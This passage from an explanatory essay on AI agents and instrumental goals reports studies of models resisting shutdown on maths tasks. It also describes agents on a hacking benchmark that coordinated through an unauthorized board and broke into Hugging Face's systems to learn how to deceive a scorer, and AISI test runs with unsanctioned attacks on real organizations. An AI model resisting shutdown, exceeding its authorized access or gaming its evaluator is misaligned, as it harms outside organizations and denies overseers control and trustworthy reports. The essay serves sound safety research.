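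Language models often failed to do this. In a typical case that Feng and colleagues describe, the agent conserved its resources and kept a balanced stock, but didn't buy enough productive assets early. Each decision looked reasonable by itself, but the agent reached the last rounds with little capacity to score. They base this finding on reading the game logs and don't give the share of games in which it happened.

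The models also overvalued Ships, the currency used for bidding. A Ship was worth one unit under the rules, but GPT-4o-mini gave three units' worth of goods for one, and Qwen-Plus asked for 5.5 units' worth. Feng and colleagues suggest that the models associated Ships with scarcity and power from their training. If so, imitation interfered with reasoning from the goal. Some of the premium might have been sensible, though, because a player short of Ships can lose a valuable technology at auction.

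Models newer than those in SidConArena may plan better. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six AI agents ran the farms, roasters and shops of a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, closely followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Their high earnings suggest that these models can manage a business over a season, but we would need to see their weekly spending to know how far they put off profit.

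### The dispute over shutdown

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested whether language models would let themselves be switched off before finishing a job. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

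The models had an instruction to solve the problems and no clear instruction to put shutdown first. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that this conflict explains the resistance. The interpretability team there ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times for each version:

| What the model knew | Runs in which it went straight to shutdown |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown in advance | 7% |
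| A shutdown might come, and it should comply | 84% |
| Shutdown took priority over everything else | 100% |
| Shutdown took priority, and a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| No instruction in advance, but shutdown came after the job | 100% |

The 7% figure is not directly comparable with Palisade's rates. Google DeepMind counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only looked around first, while Palisade counted only successful resistance. Google DeepMind also told Gemini exactly how to comply in the clearer versions, because the model had sometimes stopped responding, thinking this was how to shut down. The same clear instructions ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each.

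Gemini's written reasoning also supports ambiguity as an explanation. Whenever it failed to comply after the advance warning, it wrote that it needed to complete its job or avoid losing its work. In 89% of those runs, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge, so it may not have interpreted the message as a real threat.

Palisade also tested the ambiguity explanation, in follow-up work released while the Google DeepMind team was writing up its results. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, telling the models to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the instructions made clear that shutdown should happen even if it interrupted the job. The figure fell to 2% only when the instructions gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.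 Schlatter and colleagues concluded that resistance may be hard to eliminate in some systems.

Google DeepMind then tried Palisade's clearer wording and confirmed that its own worked better. The team took this as further evidence that behaviour depends on wording, which would be surprising if the models had a strong desire to survive, but accepted that they might still have a mild preference for survival. Ambiguity seems to explain almost all of the behaviour of GPT-5 and o3. It explains Grok 4's behaviour less well, and Google DeepMind did not try its instructions on that model. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that the test is a single task in which no one would be seriously harmed, so it provides little evidence about shutdown when the stakes are high.

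Newer models have also refused to stop, for a different reason. Partway through the SysAdmin runs, Azarm and colleagues sent a security alert telling the model to abandon its work and containing a code from its original instructions. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of the alerts. Both questioned whether the alert was genuine. Claude wrote that a real alert would come as a system message, but the experimenters could not send one during a run. They recorded these refusals separately from power-seeking.

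An agent can resist shutdown for instrumental reasons without valuing survival for its own sake, and readers of the Google DeepMind post disagreed about whether Gemini had done so. One commenter argued that Gemini had probably recognized that survival would help it finish its task, but had given more weight to explicit instructions. Another distinguished this narrow reasoning, which depends on the task, from a general tendency toward self-preservation, for which the tests gave no evidence. The first commenter replied that instrumental convergence requires only the narrow reasoning, since an agent that applies it to many different tasks will try to survive in all of them.

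The result when shutdown came after the job fits that reply, even though Google DeepMind presents it as evidence against a survival drive. Gemini needed to keep running only until it had submitted its answers. It complied with shutdown immediately in 7% of runs when it still had problems to solve and in all runs when it had submitted its answers, which is what we should expect if it wanted to survive only in order to finish. But a model that merely obeyed its instructions would do the same. A clear order to stop before the job is done can distinguish the two explanations. Gemini obeyed that order, which a paperclip maximizer would not have done.

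The first commenter expects instrumental reasoning to become stronger as developers train models on longer tasks. Researchers could test this by giving the same model the same clear order to stop when it has an hour, a week or a year of work left. If the model resisted more when it had more work left, obedience alone would not explain the difference.

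## What AI agents have done on real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and other developers disclosed attacks on real organizations that summer. The agents sought information and access they weren't authorized to take. To judge what we can learn from this about delaying a goal, we need to know why the agents sought these things, how long they put off their task to get them, and how common such behaviour is.

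### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The researchers studied more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents’ actions and written reasoning.

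OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. Agents that found their task impossible often looked for a way to cheat, and about 1,200 agents shared ideas on an unauthorized message board.

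Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they spent the next few days looking for a way to deceive it. On 11 July, they turned to attacking Hugging Face, mainly hoping to find out how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part.

OpenAI had not set up any such check. An agent could have had a perfect score by submitting its flag on the first day.

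Given what the agents believed, the delay made some sense. Submitting an answer ended an agent's run, so it couldn't learn from a failed attempt and had to do its learning first. An agent certain that the scorer will reject its flag gains nothing by submitting it early, and might gain something by using its remaining budget to look for a better method.

These agents spent nearly all their time preparing, but only because submitting their work took a moment. They were gathering information for a task they already had, in runs that lasted days at most, which is very different from spending decades building up capacity.

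### What the agents wanted to find

Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
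| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

GPT-5.6 Sol classified understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60 of the agents, and finding solutions or records as the main motive for about 30. These figures are rough. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the classifications in detail, and GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing.

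Early reports gave a different motive. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test, and The Decoder described a break-in to steal solutions. That was a reasonable guess from the agents' behaviour, since an agent may copy the same dataset either to get answers or to understand the scorer. Their written reasoning better supports the second motive. Many agents were already confident that their task was impossible, and an impossible task has no legitimate solution to steal. Even so, Wijk and colleagues found the two motives hard to separate in many cases.

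The agents' interest in infrastructure and credentials comes closest to seeking general resources. Agents often didn't know clearly how the attack would help them, and joined in the general hope of finding something useful to share. This could be instrumental reasoning, since access to a large system might be useful for a purpose the agent hasn't thought of yet. It could also be a habit from training. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, goes further, arguing that the agents communicated because their training had rewarded it.

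OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Misra's explanation is compatible with that, because training can reward behaviour that a particular task forbids. OpenAI had instructed the agents to use only the specified weakness, and many acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. They were apparently trying to get a passing score rather than do the task as OpenAI had set it. It is harder to say whether they wanted the score for its own sake.

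### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some of the agents on the message board did not try to protect themselves, although Omohundro and Bostrom both expected advanced agents to do so. The agent that started the board was running out of budget when a newcomer arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent passed on its notes so that the newcomer could take over the research. A paperclip maximizer might likewise hand its factory to a better maximizer, because more paperclips would get made.

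Other agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own task or end their run, because the rest of the board could learn about the scorer or the test system from the results. One hesitated to give up its very large remaining budget. But it had already seen its flag and believed this would disqualify it, so it concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) says the agents "sacrificed their own". A commentator in War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* interprets this as "instrumental self-sacrifice", in which ending one agent's run serves the group, but warns against attributing loyalty or fear of death to the agents.

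The agent had little to lose by helping because it was unlikely to pass, but that doesn't explain why it helped. If it had cared only about its own score, it would have had no reason to prefer helping to doing nothing. It must also have cared somewhat about the other agents, had a habit of cooperating, or tended to treat their requests as instructions. Wijk and colleagues found many cases in which agents said they wanted to help "peers", and few in which they bargained for something in return.

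Agents that expected to pass had more reason to be careful. One was close to submitting when it considered an experiment on the scorer. It estimated that the experiment had less than a 5% chance of helping and more than a 20% chance of ruining its task, so it cancelled it. This is much as value-of-information theory recommends, though the agent's estimates may have been poor.

### How often agents do such things

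*Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs altogether. The researchers had deliberately given the models access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations.

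| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The overall rate of 8% therefore depends heavily on which models AISI chose to test. The 10 runs also weren't independent. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and used the accounts and other material it left behind.

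AISI concluded that the agent was trying to complete the challenge. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led agents to believe they couldn't solve it without going beyond the intended scope. But this doesn't fully explain what happened, because agents sometimes acted the same way when they had the instructions they needed. AISI is not certain when the agent understood that its actions affected the real world, and can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

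Even in this test, the 8% is a share of runs, not of actions. If each run had 1,000 actions, the 19 unsanctioned ones would be about 0.016% of the total across all runs. But this count, like the measure of power-seeking in the SysAdmin experiment, leaves out the preparation that the task requires, which could be most of the work in a hacking challenge.

The share of agents that joined the Hugging Face attack also depends on which agents are counted. The 700 participants were 58% of the 1,200 agents on the message board. Of the 533 agents already active there when the attack took off, more than 90% joined in. But if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the low end of "tens of thousands", the participants were 3.5% of them. Wijk and colleagues found most of their transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board, so their data can't show what the other agents did.

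Most incident reports don't include the number of runs. Suppose 50 incidents come to light and developers detect half of those that happen, so the total is 100. The true rate is 1 in 10,000 if the agents completed a million runs, but 1 in 10 million if they completed a billion. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the agents' motives. A complete log would be a great improvement, but calculating a rate also requires counting the runs in which nothing went wrong.

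Incident reports also overrepresent conspicuous behaviour, such as seizing access, and underrepresent ordinary preparation. AISI's security team noticed the incident because of unusual data transfers. An agent that quietly studied machine design for a week before making its first paperclip would set off no alarm, even though that is the behaviour we would look for as evidence of delay. We therefore can't use these reports to estimate what share of an agent's activity is instrumental. To measure that, researchers would need to classify every step, including the harmless ones, in a random sample of complete logs from everyday use.

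Everyday use also differs from these tests. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that the guardrails on its released products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. If so, a similar attack would be less likely to succeed, but we still wouldn't know how often agents would attempt one.

### Agents that sustain themselves

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, has warned of agents with much longer plans. According to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control*, the researcher Ben Hayum calls the agents in the summer's incidents "persistent" because they overstepped their limits while pursuing a task. He contrasts them with "sovereign" agents, which would get their own computing power, copy themselves across networks and resist shutdown.

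Hayum describes three ways an agent could become sovereign. Somebody could tell it to survive, it could have a task so long or difficult that it never ends, or it could conclude that surviving is the best way to carry out its mission. In the first case, survival is the agent's final goal, so instrumental convergence isn't needed to explain its behaviour. The third case is the standard argument for self-preservation. The second adds an endless horizon, which can lead an agent to postpone its goal for ever.

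CNAS's evidence so far is much more limited than its forecasts. The summer's incidents happened, but they involved persistent agents. Its example of an attempt at sovereignty is Conway, a platform launched in February 2026. Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora*, another account of the CNAS report, attributes to the platform itself the claim that Conway can cover its own costs, reproduce and develop without human help. Hayum adds that agents had limited abilities at that time but have improved considerably since.

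Hayum thinks sovereign agents might build infrastructure that nobody could shut down, become a permanent part of society and train more capable successors. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Gulf News about a similar possibility, in which an agent moves to rented or hacked hardware and finds money to pay for it. These forecasts deserve attention, but they don't show that any agent has gone through a long investment phase.

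An agent that paid its own computing bills for years would be more relevant to delay than the July attack, but we would still need to know what it was saving for. If it had been told only to survive, it would have no switching time, because accumulating resources would already serve its final goal.

### What behaviour reveals about a goal

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that many different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. One of them gives zero reward for everything, which makes all actions equally good. Watching the agent for longer in the same situation doesn't remove this ambiguity.

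The paperclip factory has a less trivial version of it. Suppose that machines can make paperclips, diamonds or more machines, that capital grows at 10% a year, and that we consider four agents equally likely:

1. One wants paperclips and has a century.
2. One wants diamonds and has a century.
3. One wants to own as many machines as possible.
4. One wants paperclips and has five years.

We then watch the agent build nothing but machines for 20 years. This rules out the agent with five years, which would have started making paperclips at once. The other three agents would all have built machines, so each now has a probability of one third. If we watch for another 50 years and see only more building, these probabilities stay the same. Behaviour is evidence for one goal over another only if it is more likely under that goal, and here it is equally likely under all three.

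We can infer something about the agent's patience from its 20 years of building. If it plans well, it must have had more than ten years ahead of it at the start, and the growth rate must exceed its combined discount and hazard rates. An observer can therefore learn a lot about an agent's horizon from an investment phase, but almost nothing about its final goal.

We also have to assume that the agent plans well. If it is still building machines in year 95, it may want machines for their own sake, or it may want paperclips and have missed its switching time. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that we cannot distinguish an agent's goals from its planning errors by its behaviour alone, even if we prefer the simplest explanation. In the July attack, somebody who knew only that the agents held valid flags and didn't submit them might have concluded that the agents didn't care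 about their scores. The agents' reasoning suggests that they cared a great deal but had a false belief about the scorer.

### Observations that would tell goals apart

In *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch proved that an observer can work out an agent's rewards, apart from a constant added to all of them, by seeing how it behaves under two different discount rates or in sufficiently different environments. The proof covers agents that choose with some randomness but favour better actions. The observer must know how each environment works and what the agent would do in every situation there, which is far more than anyone knows about a real AI agent.

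In the factory, three observations would separate the remaining agents, provided that each agent knows about the change:

| What happens | Wants paperclips | Wants diamonds | Wants machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deadline moves to five years away | Makes paperclips | Makes diamonds | Keeps building |
| Machines built from now on cannot make paperclips | Stops building | Keeps building | Keeps building |
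| The original switching time passes | Makes paperclips | Makes diamonds | Keeps building |

The second test is useful because it can identify the paperclip maximizer decades before production is due to start. But none of the tests is foolproof, because an agent that expects its operators to shut it down if they discover its goal has a reason to behave like a different agent whenever it suspects a test.

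The record of the Hugging Face attack contains rough versions of the first two tests. The agents had different budgets, so some had a much nearer deadline than others. Some with large budgets cited this as a reason to explore, while many volunteers for risky experiments had little budget left. We would expect this from agents that plan around how much time they have left. But other agents deliberately recruited volunteers who were near the end of their runs, which partly explains the pattern. OpenAI kept the exact budgets confidential, so a proper comparison is difficult.

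There is also some evidence about how agents treat resources that don't help with their goal. One of the main coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's servers might be connected to the programs it was supposed to break into. It sent agents to check, and when they found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. An agent that wanted access for its own sake would have had no reason to lose interest. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget. Some of the remaining agents kept trying to use their access until Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems. Wijk and colleagues don't know what use, if any, the agents made of that access.

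Evidence from after the switching time is missing. Many of the runs stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because of something outside the agents' control, so those agents probably had no chance to submit an answer. Wijk and colleagues didn't examine closely what other agents submitted as their budgets ran out. If an agent had found a reliable way to deceive the scorer and submitted its flag straight away, that would suggest it had wanted access in order to pass the test. If it had kept breaking into servers after finding one, passing the test would no longer explain its behaviour.
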